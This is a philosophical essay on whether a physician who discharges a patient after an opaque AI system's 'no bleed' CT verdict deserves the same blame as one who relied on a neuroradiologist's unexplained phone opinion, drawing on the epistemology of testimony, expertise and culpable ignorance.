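# Relying on opaque AI and relying on a colleague's unexplained opinion: is the blame the same?

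## What is being compared?

Professionals often act on opinions without hearing the reasons for them. A surgeon operates based on a pathologist's one-line report, and an architect accepts a structural engineer's approval of a design. If the opinion turns out to be wrong, people seldom blame the professional who acted on it, as long as the specialist was a sensible person to ask. Artificial intelligence now supplies some of these opinions, often through opaque systems. An opaque system is one whose user cannot follow how it gets from input to output, and often nobody else can either. Philosophers disagree about whether relying on such a system deserves the same judgement as relying on a colleague.

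### One scan, two advisers

A patient arrives at an emergency department four hours after the start of a sudden, severe headache. The physician on duty worries about a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is bleeding into the space around the brain, and orders a CT scan of the head. In one version, a neuroradiologist, a doctor who specialises in images of the brain, phones to say "no bleed". In the other, an AI system that the hospital has validated for the purpose outputs the same words. The physician gets no reasons in either version and sends the patient home, but the patient does have a bleed.

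Subarachnoid haemorrhage causes about 5% of acute-onset headaches in emergency patients and carries a 50% risk of serious disability or death at one year, according to *Shifts in Diagnostic Testing for Headache in the Emergency Department*. Still, acting on the neuroradiologist's word is ordinary practice. The 2022 guidelines from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence treat the condition as excluded if a radiologist reports a clear scan taken within six hours of onset, and advise against a routine lumbar puncture afterwards, as summarised in *Diagnosis of subarachnoid haemorrhage*. But *Diagnostic evaluation of suspected aneurysmal subarachnoid hemorrhage after negative CT* (Rawson, Somani and colleagues, 2026) calls the best next step after a clear scan controversial. Suppose the physician's hospital follows the guidelines, so skipping the puncture is not in itself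 a fault.

The AI version is more hypothetical, because the products now on sale mostly do a different job. In November 2025 the US device regulator, the FDA, cleared Scaida BrainCT-ICH to flag suspected bleeds so that radiologists can read those scans sooner (FDA, 2025). Under the clearance, the tool is not a diagnostic device, and scans without a flag still go through the normal process. Another FDA clearance, for Annalise Enterprise CTB Triage Trauma, warns against using the results on their own for clinical decisions or to rule findings out. *With AI tool, SGH detects brain bleeding from CT scans* (Yap, 2026) describes iScreen, a Singapore General Hospital tool that texts both the neuroradiologist and the attending doctor when it detects a suspected bleed and shows no reading for other scans.

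A physician who took the absence of a text message for an all-clear would be misusing the tool, and her mistake would be easy to identify. The case is more interesting if the hospital has tested the system for ruling out bleeds and authorised staff to use it that way. Otherwise we are comparing a specialist doing a specialist's job with a tool doing a job that nobody approved it for.

### Three ways to lack an explanation

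An unexplained opinion is a judgment given without reasons. The adviser may be withholding the reasons, may have reasons the hearer could not follow, or may have none.

The neuroradiologist on the phone could give most of his reasons. He could say which parts of the scan he checked and why a faint white line is calcium and not blood, but the call lasts ten seconds and nobody asks. In *Black-Box Expertise and AI Discourse*, Boyd (2023) uses "black-box expertise" for a more troubling case, in which experts publish a conclusion but make the method, evidence or reasoning unavailable even to someone who wants to check. Boyd's example is the consulting firm McKinsey's estimate that generative AI could add up to $4.4 trillion to the global economy, which rested on a proprietary database and more than 100 unnamed experts. Boyd worries that such silence makes real experts harder to tell from pretenders,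 because non-experts recognise experts partly by how they explain themselves and respond to criticism. The physician is better placed than someone who reads the McKinsey estimate in a newspaper, because she knows that the hospital hired the neuroradiologist and she can ring him back.

Reasons can also exist without being useful to the person who needs them. Ross (2022) points out in *AI and the expert* that a doctor can make medical reasoning only partly understandable to a patient, and that full transparency would require the patient to go through something like the doctor's own training. An emergency physician could follow much of a neuroradiologist's explanation of a scan, but she probably could not tell a sound judgement about a subtle finding from a plausible mistake.

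Image classifiers, the kind of AI that sorts pictures into categories such as "bleed" and "no bleed", cannot give reasons for their outputs. Mishra, in *Black-box AI in Medicine*, attributes this to scale, because a deep-learning network passes an image through many layers, from individual pixels up to larger patterns, and its output depends on more variables and interactions than a human mind can track. Engineers can apply explanation methods afterwards, and some of the most popular fit a second, simpler model to the original's behaviour. Mishra describes the results as in some sense the second model's "best guesses" about how the network decided. Commercial bleed detectors often mark the suspicious region with a box or a heat map, which shows a doctor where to look. A "no bleed" result has no region to mark, so the output that matters in this case is also the hardest to check against the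 image.

Human experts may sometimes be in the same position, if a verdict comes from trained perception and the expert works out the reasons afterwards.

Language models don't fit neatly into any of these groups. Current ones give reasons on request, at whatever length and level the user likes, but those may not be the reasons that produced the answer. They may instead be what Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, calls "reason-shaped prose". Medical imaging is moving the same way. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) describes an investigational system from Aidoc that drafts comprehensive radiology reports directly from the images. An AI adviser that returns a paragraph of findings is therefore realistic, but the two-word version is more useful here because it gives the physician exactly what the phone call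 gave her.

These differences matter for blame. A physician who doesn't ask for an adviser's reasons passes up a chance to catch an error, but only if the adviser has reasons to give. If the adviser has none, any failing must lie in the earlier decision to depend on that kind of adviser.

### Relying, trusting and deferring

Testimony is a source of belief in which a speaker tells a hearer that something is so. The phone call is testimony on any account, but whether the AI output counts is disputed. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025) argues that a speaker testifies only by taking responsibility for what is said, and that no machine can do this.

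To rely on a source is to act on the expectation that it is right. People rely on thermometers and lifts as well as on each other. Trust includes that expectation, but people who trust a source also hold it answerable for letting them down, meaning that they can fairly demand its reasons. If the neuroradiologist missed an obvious bleed because he was watching football, the physician can resent it and demand an account from him. If the AI system missed one, she can be angry, but she can only demand an account from a person.

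Ross, for example, uses the words differently. For Ross, a tool's trustworthiness depends on how it typically performs, including how accurate it is and whether small changes in the input disrupt its results, and doctors can trust a diagnostic tool such as a scanner as well as a person. Some of the disagreement over "trust in AI" is therefore about what the word means. "Reliance" fits both versions of the case and leaves open whether the physician could have trusted the machine in the fuller sense.

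Deference is a narrower kind of reliance, in which someone adopts a source's verdict because it is that source's verdict. A physician who studies the scan, sees no blood and takes the neuroradiologist's phone call as confirmation relies on him without simply deferring to him. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma distinguish deferring to an AI that disagrees with the clinician from overruling it and from seeking a second human opinion. In the headache case, the physician has only a suspicion, not a settled opinion that could be overruled. In both versions, the verdict removes her suspicion and she defers.

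### Blame, causes and excuses

The physician is causally responsible in both versions, because a patient kept in hospital might have had treatment in time, so the discharge helped cause the harm. This does not establish that she was at fault. Legal liability is a separate question of who must pay or face a penalty, and the law can make a hospital pay for an employee's error without anyone judging the hospital's managers to be bad people. Blameworthiness is about whether the physician deserves criticism or resentment for what she did.

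Mishra distinguishes several conditions that a clinician must meet to be morally responsible for a bad outcome. These include acting freely, causing the outcome, and an epistemic condition concerning what the clinician knew or should have known. If nobody forced the physician to follow either adviser, freedom and causation are the same in both versions, which leaves the epistemic condition. She did not know about the bleed, so the question is whether her ignorance came from some earlier failing that makes it culpable, such as relying on a source she should not have relied on.

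There are also two ways to escape blame. A person can justify an act by arguing that it was right, at least given what they had to go on, or excuse it by conceding that it was wrong but denying that this was their fault. "A neuroradiologist read the scan and told me it was clear" is normally a justification, because most doctors would say that discharging the patient was the correct decision even though it turned out badly. "The hospital told us to use the system and hid the report showing that it misses small bleeds" sounds more like an excuse.

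Sparrow and Flenady apply a version of this distinction, which they take from the philosopher John McDowell, to people who vouch for machines. To vouch is to take responsibility for the quality of a source's output. Someone who vouches for a system and, when challenged, can only cite its output has offered an exculpation but not a justification, which would have to include reasons for thinking the machine reliable. The distinction matters when interpreting verdicts about blame, because two physicians might both go unblamed, one because she acted well and the other because nobody could have expected her to know better. A hospital ought to prefer the first kind of physician.

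### Which colleague?

The claim that we forgive people for trusting a colleague is true only of some colleagues. Deference without reasons is easiest to defend when the colleague is a specialist in another field, as the neuroradiologist is here. Ross uses the classic account by the philosopher John Hardwig, who argued in 1985 that a layperson can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons, even if the layperson has not done the relevant inquiry, is not competent to do it, cannot assess the expert's evidence and may not even understand it. The physician fits this description only partly, but she comes close when the findings are subtle.

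How we judge the physician depends on whose opinion she relied on. If a fellow emergency physician glances at the scan in the corridor and says it looks fine, she is relying on a peer with about the same skill, and she could have looked for herself. A resident, a doctor still in specialist training, is a supervised junior. Residents often give the immediate preliminary reading in an emergency, and *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* uses those readings as the benchmark for a commercial AI tool. A senior radiologist who signs off a resident's "no bleed" without opening the images has neglected part of the job, because a supervisor is there to check. A physician who discharged the patient on the word of a stranger who happened to answer the radiology phone would be reckless even if the stranger turned out to be right.

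An AI system can resemble any of these, depending partly on its accuracy. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial systems on 3,902 emergency head scans from a Stockholm hospital, 176 of which showed a bleed. It compared the systems with the on-call reader, typically a resident, and with the board-certified radiologist who read each scan again within a few days. The right-hand column, calculated from the paper's counts, shows how often a "no bleed" was wrong, which is the figure that matters most to the physician.

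| Reader | Bleeds detected | Wrong "no bleed" verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Board-certified second reader | 95.5% | 8 of 3,717 (about 1 in 465) |
| Best AI system (Aidoc) | 90.3% | 17 of 3,704 (about 1 in 218) |
| On-call first reader | 86.4% | 24 of 3,729 (about 1 in 155) |
| Second AI system | 63.6% | 64 of 3,696 (about 1 in 58) |
| Third AI system | 61.4% | 68 of 3,689 (about 1 in 54) |

The best system did about as well as the on-call doctors and somewhat worse than the second readers, while the other two missed more than a third of the bleeds. All three had regulatory clearance. The table probably overstates the accuracy of both the doctors and the systems a little, because the researchers counted a scan as clear without further checks if both radiologists and all three systems called it clear. It may overstate the specialist's accuracy in particular, since the second reading was part of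 a double-reading routine and not a quick opinion by phone.

Accuracy alone doesn't settle whether an AI tool is more like a junior colleague or a specialist, because someone also has a duty to check a junior's work. The FDA (2026) treated an AI tool in much the same way when it cleared Brainomix 360 Hyperdensity, which outlines and measures unusually bright areas on head scans, and instructed that a physician should review the output along with the original images. A physician who skips that review seems more like a supervisor who doesn't check a junior's work than like someone deferring to a specialist.

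The most demanding comparison, and the fairest to the machine, is between the neuroradiologist and a system that misses bleeds no more often than he does and that the hospital allows physicians to act on without a further reading. If the blame for relying on them still differs, accuracy cannot explain the difference.

### Two answers

One answer is that the same test applies to both. Ross argues that societies already use opaque processes for serious decisions whenever laypeople defer to experts, and sees no special reason to reject in AI what people accept in humans. On this view, deferring to a doctor is responsible because the doctor has expertise and institutions such as licensing boards verify it, and neither has to be uniquely human. The same test can still give different results. Ross would allow an opaque system in a serious matter only if no transparent process could do the task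 equally well, and concedes that society's experience with opaque AI is short and "checkered". Someone who holds this view could easily blame the physician in the AI version but not in the colleague version, on the ground that she lacked good reason to rely on that particular system.

The other answer is that the two differ in kind. Sparrow and Flenady hold that asserting something commits the speaker to defending it, and that only a being that can bear responsibility can make that commitment. A machine's output is therefore not in itself a reason for belief, and becomes one only when a human vouches for it. Someone whose peers respect their judgement may be able to vouch for a machine after observing a long record of reliable performance, even without understanding how it works. So Sparrow and Flenady could also find the discharge reasonable in the validated case. But the physician would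 then have been relying on whoever validated the system, and if nobody had vouched for it, she could not justify believing "no bleed" by pointing to the machine.

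## When is a professional to blame for trusting a colleague's unexplained opinion?

Both answers compare relying on the machine with relying on a colleague, so they need an account of when relying on the colleague is reasonable and when it is blameworthy. That account draws on work in epistemology about when a person is justified in believing an expert, and on work in moral philosophy about when a person who acted on a false belief is to blame.

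### Good reasons at second hand

Ross extends to opaque AI an argument from Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). Hardwig argues that a layperson can rationally believe something because they have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for it. The layperson's reasons show that the expert has carried out the inquiry that the question requires and so "knows what he's talking about". In the headache case, the physician believes "no bleed" because the man on the phone is a neuroradiologist who has just examined this patient's scan.

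Hardwig supports this mainly by pointing out what follows if we deny it. If rational belief required people to have the evidence themselves, most beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational, and they would become less rational as the culture learned more. This would be true of specialists' beliefs too. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, for which about 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years just collecting the data. Many authors of such a paper don't know how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it. If the paper contains knowledge, its authors must be relying on each other much as a layperson relies on them.

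Hardwig also claims that B's reasons are not evidence for the belief, because the case for the belief gets no stronger when B learns that A has evidence. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* rejects this claim. The dispute matters little here, as long as both sides accept that B's reasons depend on A's. If the neuroradiologist had opened another patient's images by mistake, nobody in the chain would have any evidence about this patient, yet the physician would be just as reasonable. Hardwig accepts that B can have good reasons even if A has none and the belief is false.

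According to Hardwig, a layperson who acknowledges someone as an expert cannot rationally refuse to defer. The layperson can raise objections, but the expert has to judge whether they are any good. The exceptions are cases where the expert may be biased, lying, unwilling to admit a mistake, covering for colleagues or giving in to pressure. Such suspicions matter more to a layperson than to a fellow expert, who can test the arguments directly. If the experts disagree, the layperson should suspend belief or admit to choosing without rational grounds.

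The physician knows too much to be a pure example of B. A distinction drawn by the philosopher Susann Wagenknecht, who studied scientists working together, fits her better. A scientist's dependence on a colleague is opaque if she lacks the expertise to do the colleague's part of the work or assess it properly, and translucent if she has the expertise but leaves the work to the colleague anyway. Much real collaboration falls somewhere in between. ("Opaque" here describes the scientist's view of the work, which the colleague may understand perfectly well.) The physician would recognise a large bleed herself, so her dependence there is translucent, but for a thin film of blood in a fold of the brain it is close to opaque. She can say that she had no means of checking the neuroradiologist on the thin film, but on the large bleed she can only say that checking was his job and she had other patients.

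Doctors do consult for that second kind of reason. *In AI we trust?* (Peterson, 2026), a physician's commentary on medicine's "consult culture", mentions hospital doctors with 30 patients who could handle most of the problems themselves but don't have the time. Others consult because they are inexperienced, or because the hospital requires it for certain conditions. Peterson also describes teams that already know what to do and want a specialist to take on some of the responsibility. Such a team isn't deferring to the specialist, so it has to justify its decision with its own reasons rather than with Hardwig's argument.

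### Believing by default or with support

Hardwig requires B to have good reasons for thinking that A is competent. Some philosophers of testimony think a hearer doesn't need such reasons. Under Tyler Burge's 1993 Acceptance Principle, people are entitled to accept whatever others present to them as true, provided they understand it and have no stronger reasons against it. C. A. J. Coady defends a similar default. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, traces these views partly to how hopeless the alternative seems, since nobody appears to have observed enough firsthand to establish that other people are generally reliable. He isn't entirely convinced, because small children can often see that a speaker is looking at the thing being discussed, such as a cat, and so may have decent evidence that people tend to talk about what they know.

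A default entitlement is hard to lose. Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, explains that for Burge it depends on whether the hearer's ability to understand and accept speech is working normally and reliably leads to true beliefs in normal conditions. Even if the speaker is a habitual liar, the hearer keeps the entitlement as long as nothing suggests that conditions have stopped being normal. So if the neuroradiologist has been misreading scans for a month and nobody has noticed, the physician is still entitled to believe him.

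Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, calls this kind of presumption "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". Fricker thinks a hearer must always assess whether the speaker is sincere and competent on the matter. To do this, she only needs to be alert to signs of trouble and respond to them, and much of the noticing can happen below awareness. She can also presume sincerity if there are no signs to the contrary. But she can presume competence only on subjects that nearly everyone gets right, such as the speaker's own name or what they had for breakfast. On anything else, she needs specific knowledge of the speaker's abilities and circumstances. She would clearly need it to trust a colleague's opinion on whether a faint white line on a CT scan is blood.

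Both views face objections. *The Ad Verecundiam Fallacy And Appeals To Expert Testimony* (2006) argues that Burge's view cannot properly separate legitimate appeals to authority from fallacious ones. Against Fricker, *In defence of gullibility* (Michaelian, 2010) cites psychological research on detecting deception, which suggests that monitoring speakers for trustworthiness is no more reliable than trusting them blindly. This is a stronger objection to assessing sincerity than to assessing competence. The physician has little reason to fear that a neuroradiologist is lying about a scan. She needs to know whether he can read it and has looked at it, and she learns that from his post and the duty rota rather than his tone of voice.

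In an ordinary hospital, the two views require almost the same of her. If she can trust him by default, she needs no reason to believe him but must respond to any reason for doubt. If she needs grounds to trust him, she must know that he is a neuroradiologist and has seen this scan. She usually knows this before she calls, because the hospital appointed him, put him on the rota and gave her the number.

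Burge's and Fricker's views differ when a physician hears a verdict from a voice she doesn't know. Goldman imagines a passer-by who states a sophisticated mathematical proposition. Whether you should believe it depends a great deal on whether the passer-by is a mathematics professor or a nine-year-old. Burge can agree, since what you know about the speaker can strengthen or defeat your default entitlement to believe what you're told. If you can't tell who is speaking, that entitlement remains on Burge's view, while on Fricker's you have no basis for trusting the speaker. Even if Burge is right about belief in general, Fricker better describes a professional's duty. Someone who asks a stranger for directions suffers the consequences of a wrong answer herself. The physician is risking her patient's life, and the patient can reasonably expect her to have had some reason for choosing that source.

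### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman's own problem is how a novice can choose between experts who disagree. Suppose that a resident has already written "possible blood" on the physician's scan when the neuroradiologist phones with "no bleed". Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might help her:

- the arguments the experts give
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals of the experts by people qualified to judge them, including formal credentials
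- signs of interest or bias
- track records

The phone call contains no arguments. If the two doctors had argued in front of her, she might have learned something even without following the details, because an expert who can answer every objection probably knows more than one who cannot. Goldman warns that quick, polished answers are poor evidence of knowledge, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too. The neuroradiologist's confident tone should therefore count for very little.

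Agreement is worth less than it appears if the experts are not independent. Goldman shows this with a calculation. Let H be the hypothesis that the scan is clear, X the event that the neuroradiologist calls it clear, and Y the event that a second radiologist does. The ratio below measures how strongly the two verdicts together support H, and the vertical bar means "given":

P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

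The last bracket measures how much the second opinion adds. Suppose the neuroradiologist calls 98% of clear scans clear, but also calls 5% of scans with a bleed clear. His verdict then has a ratio of 19.6. If the second radiologist always repeats what he says, the last bracket is 1 and her agreement adds nothing, however good he is. If she reads the scan separately, with the same accuracy and mistakes unrelated to his, the ratio rises to 384. If she looks at the images after hearing his verdict, and agrees with 99% of his correct "clear" readings and 60% of his incorrect ones, it rises only to about 32. So before the physician takes comfort from two radiologists having seen the scan, she should find out whether the second one knew the first one's verdict.

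Credentials give the physician more reason to trust the neuroradiologist than the resident. Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, because examiners certify candidates who have mastered the methods and facts that the examiners consider fundamental. Credentials also lengthen the chain of dependence, since the physician now has good reasons to believe that a certifying board has good reasons to believe that the neuroradiologist can read scans. Hardwig points out that checking experts this way refines our reliance on them but does not end it.

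Bias can be obvious even to a novice. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. A salaried neuroradiologist gains nothing by calling a scan clear. But if he had reported the same scan as normal an hour earlier, he would have a reason not to find blood on it now.

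Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence a novice can get. Someone who cannot read scans cannot judge a radiologist's past readings from the scans, but Goldman answers that a question can be beyond a novice at one time and easy later. In 2001, hardly anyone could have said whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day people there will only have to look up. Similarly, the physician learns that a "no bleed" reading was wrong if the patient comes back with a second, larger haemorrhage.

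Her own impression that a colleague has never been wrong is weak evidence that he is reliable, though. At the error rates in the Stockholm study, 100 "no bleed" verdicts would contain an average of 0.2 misses from a board-certified specialist and 0.6 from an on-call doctor. She would probably see no mistakes from either, and some patients whose bleeds were missed would go to a different hospital. A hospital that collects thousands of readings can judge reliability much better, which is one reason she is entitled to rely on its choice of neuroradiologist.

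### Culpable ignorance

A person can hold an unjustified belief without being to blame for acting on it. According to Mishra, a person meets the epistemic condition for blame only if they knew, or are at fault for not knowing, both the consequences of the act and the alternatives to it. A doctor who fails to cure a disease is blameless if nobody has discovered the treatment, but not if he doesn't know the treatment because he wasn't paying attention at medical school.

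Most philosophers in this debate agree that ignorance is culpable only if it comes from an earlier failing for which the person is to blame. It is harder to say what makes the earlier failing blameworthy. Suppose the hospital emailed its staff on Monday to say that one of its scanners was producing blurred images and that any scan from it should be repeated. The physician didn't read the email, and on Wednesday she accepted a "no bleed" opinion based on a blurred scan. On this view, whether she is to blame for accepting it depends on whether she is to blame for not reading the email. She didn't read it because she believed that urgent warnings never come by email. She believed that because she had missed an induction session, which she thought was optional. For each failing, she can offer another false belief as an excuse.

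This is the regress described by the philosophers Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen. If culpable ignorance always needs an earlier blameworthy act, and ignorance can excuse that act too, the chain can end only in something the person did while knowing it was wrong. Zimmerman concludes that people are to blame much less often than we suppose, because such acts are uncommon. Rosen argues that we often cannot tell whether someone acted against her own better judgement or had talked herself into thinking it was all right. The physician may not remember which she did with the email, and an inquiry has even less evidence. Rosen would deny that her colleagues can be confident in blaming her, though he would not say that she is innocent.

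One reply, which Mishra takes from William FitzPatrick, is that ignorance is culpable if it results from vices such as arrogance, laziness or dismissiveness, even if the person never knowingly exercised them. On this view, the physician's ignorance is culpable if she ignores hospital emails because she looks down on administrators. A defender of the regress will ask whether she is to blame for being dismissive, and it isn't obvious that she chose to be.

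Mishra relies more on reasonable foreseeability, the idea that people can be to blame for what they should have known. Whether a physician is to blame then depends on whether she could reasonably have been expected to foresee the harm, even if she didn't. If the hospital has told its doctors what they need to know and how to keep up with it, we don't need to find an earlier act that she knew was wrong. Mishra notes that the law of medical negligence uses a similar test, though the law could be mistaken about morality.

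This seems right for professionals, who take on known duties in exchange for other people's reliance. It doesn't quite refute Rosen, who could accept that the hospital may hold her to the standard, retrain her and even dismiss her, while still doubting that she deserves resentment. But even with that doubt, we can still judge most of what we want to judge about the phone call, such as whether other doctors should do the same thing next time.

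Blame also depends on how hard it was to find out. Mishra suggests that blame lessens when the right belief is difficult to identify, even if it doesn't lessen when finding out merely takes effort. A physician can easily open an email, but it is hard for anyone outside radiology to work out how often a neuroradiologist misses small bleeds and whether that rate is acceptable. It would be unfair to blame the physician equally for failing to do each.

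Mishra then raises a puzzle that the foreseeability test doesn't settle. A physician uses an AI system that is as accurate at diagnosis as he is, and it disagrees with him. Without much thought, he follows the rule that you can stick to your own view when an equal disagrees. His diagnosis is wrong and the patient suffers. His reasoning looks careless, and Mishra compares him to a layperson who thumps someone on the back to help with breathing trouble and makes it worse. The layperson isn't excused just because some doctors would have done the same, since the doctors would have had proper reasons. But some philosophers who have studied disagreement defend the physician's rule, partly because it is intuitive. If intuition is a good enough reason for them, it is hard to see why it isn't good enough for him. Mishra considers three responses without choosing among them: the physician is culpable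 because he skipped the deliberation that the philosophers went through, he isn't culpable because there may be no real expertise on the question, or the standard by which he is culpable needs revising.

The puzzle also applies to deference. The physician who accepts "no bleed" probably follows an unexamined rule that specialists know best. Hardwig defends something close to that rule, but she hasn't read his defense. If she needed a theory of expertise to avoid blame, almost every doctor would be culpable every day. It makes more sense to look for particular mistakes that her training should have taught her to avoid.

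### Five faults

In each of the following variations on the phone call, the physician makes one mistake that she did not make in the original, and the patient again goes home with a bleed.

- She asks the wrong person. A radiographer, who takes scans but doesn't interpret them, answers the radiology phone and says that it looks clear. She doesn't ask who is speaking. She lacks the specific knowledge of the speaker's competence that Fricker requires, and five seconds would have been enough to discover that. If the switchboard had wrongly announced him as the neuroradiologist, she would have had good reasons of Hardwig's kind, and the mistake would have been the switchboard's.

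- She asks about something outside the colleague's field. The neuroradiologist correctly says that he can see no blood on the scan. She asks whether the patient can go home, he says "I should think so", and she treats this as settling the matter. He is an authority on the image. Whether it is safe to discharge a patient he has never examined, who may need other tests, is a question for her or a neurologist. Competence belongs to a person on a subject, so his skill with scans doesn't carry over.

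- She withholds facts. The patient collapsed when the headache began, but her request says only "headache", and the neuroradiologist gives the scan a routine reading. Popowicz, in *The Epistemic Authority of Practice*, points out that the person consulting an authority sometimes has relevant evidence that the authority lacks, as patients do about their own symptoms. The physician is in the same position with the neuroradiologist. She has good reasons to believe that he can answer the question she put to him, but it was an incomplete question.

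- She ignores a warning sign. The patient is a man, and the neuroradiologist says, "No bleed, you can tell her the good news." He may have misspoken, or he may have the wrong patient's images open. Goldman describes a motorist who sits with closed eyes, listening to someone name the colours of passing cars, and then looks up to find that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. Whatever justification the listener had is gone. Burge and Fricker would agree about this case, because even a default entitlement gives way to a defeater.

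- She skips a cheap check when the stakes are high. The neuroradiologist says, "No bleed on a first look, and I'll have the finer images in ten minutes." She needs the bed and discharges the patient at once. Popowicz notes that people who consult an authority can have more or less at risk in accepting the answer. Here a delay of ten minutes stands against a disease that leaves half its victims dead or seriously disabled within a year.

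The last fault needs a limit, because a doctor could always check something else. A lumbar puncture is not cheap, and the guidelines her hospital follows don't require one here. Looking at the scan herself is a closer call. Suppose a one-minute look would catch a quarter of the specialist's misses. At the Stockholm rate of 1 miss in 465, she would find one bleed in roughly 1,860 scans, after 31 hours of looking. That might well be worthwhile, but it would take those hours from other patients and raise some false alarms. If her hospital doesn't ask her to look, she hasn't clearly done anything wrong by not looking. If she does look and sees something white, Hardwig's advice is to ring the neuroradiologist back and ask him about it.

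Any of these faults leaves her open to criticism. Whether she is also to blame for the harm depends on what would have happened without the fault. If the neuroradiologist would also have missed the bleed, her failure to insist on speaking to him instead of the radiographer was careless but made no difference to the patient.

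## Is an AI output testimony or an instrument reading?

In all five faults, the physician relies on something a person told her. In the AI version, the same two words appear on a screen, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone has told her anything. If the output counts as testimony, we should judge her as we would someone who believed a colleague. If it is an instrument reading, the better comparison is someone who used a thermometer or a laboratory assay, and hardly anyone expects a nurse to know how a thermometer works before acting on its reading.

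### Standing behind one's words

On the assurance view of testimony, a speaker gives the hearer a reason to believe something by taking responsibility for its truth. Faulkner (2021), in *The Presumption of Assurance*, compares this to a guarantee or a promise. Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, distinguishes telling someone something from merely asserting it where they can hear. Suppose a man plainly needs to know the time, and a woman tells him it is noon. If he doesn't think this gives him any reason to believe it, Hinchman argues, he slights her by refusing her invitation to trust her. He wouldn't be slighting her if he only doubted her watch. A neuroradiologist could feel slighted in this way if the physician ignored his reading of a scan and asked for another reader, but repeating a CT scan doesn't slight the scanner.

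In return, the speaker must have a reason for what he says. If someone challenges the hearer's belief, the hearer can demand that reason from the speaker, and a speaker who has none has culpably misled him. Nickel, in *Assurance views of testimony*, describes this as passing the buck. When a senior doctor asks the physician how she knew there was no bleed, she can answer that the neuroradiologist told her, and the senior doctor can then ask him how he knew.

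Richard Moran's *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) holds that this sort of reason differs in kind from ordinary evidence. Graham, reviewing Moran's later book *The Exchange of Words* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, illustrates the contrast with a fridge. If you watch someone get up to fetch another beer, you have evidence that there is beer in the fridge. If they tell you that there is, they also give you a right to complain if there isn't. On Graham's reconstruction, you can then reason that they would not have given you that right unless they could back up the claim, so there are probably good reasons for it.

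Moran also argues that tellings can't simply be evidence. If we learn that someone left a footprint on purpose to make us believe something, we stop trusting the footprint, yet we still trust what people tell us when we know they are saying it to make us believe it. Graham replies that whether we should distrust the footprint depends on why the person left it, since evidence arranged for our benefit may be perfectly good. That seems right, and an AI display in a hospital is evidence of this kind.

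Nickel has a better example of what an assurance can add. Henrik wants to know whether some leftovers are safe to eat, and he has a detector that reads Serena's beliefs from her brain waves. It correctly shows that she thinks they are. But Henrik has recently had food poisoning and wants stronger evidence than she would want for herself. If she knows this and tells him the leftovers are safe, she takes responsibility for meeting his standard as well as her own. The neuroradiologist can take the same kind of responsibility for meeting a physician's standard. He might think a scan is clear but hesitate to say "no bleed" to a physician who is about to send the patient home based on that answer. An AI system applies whatever threshold its developer or the hospital has set, regardless of who is using it.

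### Whether reliability is enough

A speaker can sincerely accept responsibility for a claim and still be wrong. Nickel calls this a persistent challenge for assurance views, because a right to complain doesn't make the belief more likely to be true. On a rival view, only the reliability of what people say matters. Its best-known cases come from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's *Learning from Words* (2008).

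In one of Lackey's examples, a schoolteacher called Stella rejects evolution on religious grounds but thinks she has a duty to teach what the scientific evidence supports. She tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, and her pupils seem to learn this from her even though she doesn't believe it. In another, brain surgery has left a woman called Bertha both misperceiving animals and lying about them, in patterns that cancel out. Whenever she sees a deer, she thinks it is a horse, but she lies and says it is a deer. Lackey concludes that we learn from speakers' words, so the words have to be reliable even if the beliefs behind them are not.

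If Lackey is right, we can't dismiss an AI output just because there is no belief behind it. But the assurance view survives these cases better than it might seem to. Stella could defend her lesson to a parent who complained by citing the fossils, while Bertha couldn't defend her report, since she thinks the animal is a horse. It isn't obvious that a hiker who takes Bertha's word knows there is a deer nearby. Someone who had heard about her operation would have good reason to believe there was a deer, but they would be using her as an instrument.

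Suppose a nurse overhears the neuroradiologist's call. Hinchman and the philosopher Benjamin McMyler think that only the person addressed gets the special reason to believe. According to Graham's review, Moran thinks that an overhearer gets the same reason, although only the person addressed has the right to complain. Moran's view is more plausible here. The nurse heard the same words from the same specialist about the same patient, and it would be strange if she had weaker grounds than the person addressed for thinking the patient safe.

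If so, the evidence an assurance provides can be separated from the accountability that comes with it. An accurate machine might provide evidence as good as the neuroradiologist's, but it can't provide the accountability.

### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady think that the missing accountability also affects the evidence. Their argument runs as follows:

1. To assert something is to act, and to take responsibility for defending the claim with reasons.
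2. Machines cannot be responsible for what they do.
3. So machines cannot assert anything, and their outputs are not testimony.
4. So those outputs can justify a belief only if a person accepts responsibility for them.

The account of assertion comes from the American philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that the meaning of a claim lies in what follows from it and what it rules out. Anyone who claims that an object is pure copper ought also to accept that it conducts electricity, deny that it is aluminium, and act accordingly. In one of Brandom's examples, a two-year-old confidently announces that the house is on fire but makes no move to grab a favourite toy and run, because the child hasn't grasped what the words commit a speaker to.

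Most writers on AI ethics accept that machines cannot be responsible. Sparrow and Flenady argue that this is because responsibility requires the possibility of remorse and punishment, and we can tell remorse from mere irritation only in creatures with expressive faces and bodies. They admit that this explanation is controversial, but the argument would work equally well with any other explanation of why machines are not responsible.

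The weak point is the move from "not testimony" to "no justification unless someone vouches", as another of Brandom's examples shows. In it, a parrot reliably squawks "That is red" when it is in front of something red, but has no idea that red things are coloured or that they are not green. For Brandom, the parrot labels things, much as a measuring instrument does, without describing them. He still allows a listener to infer from the squawk that something red is there, because the two reliably go together. A photocell supports the same kind of inference.

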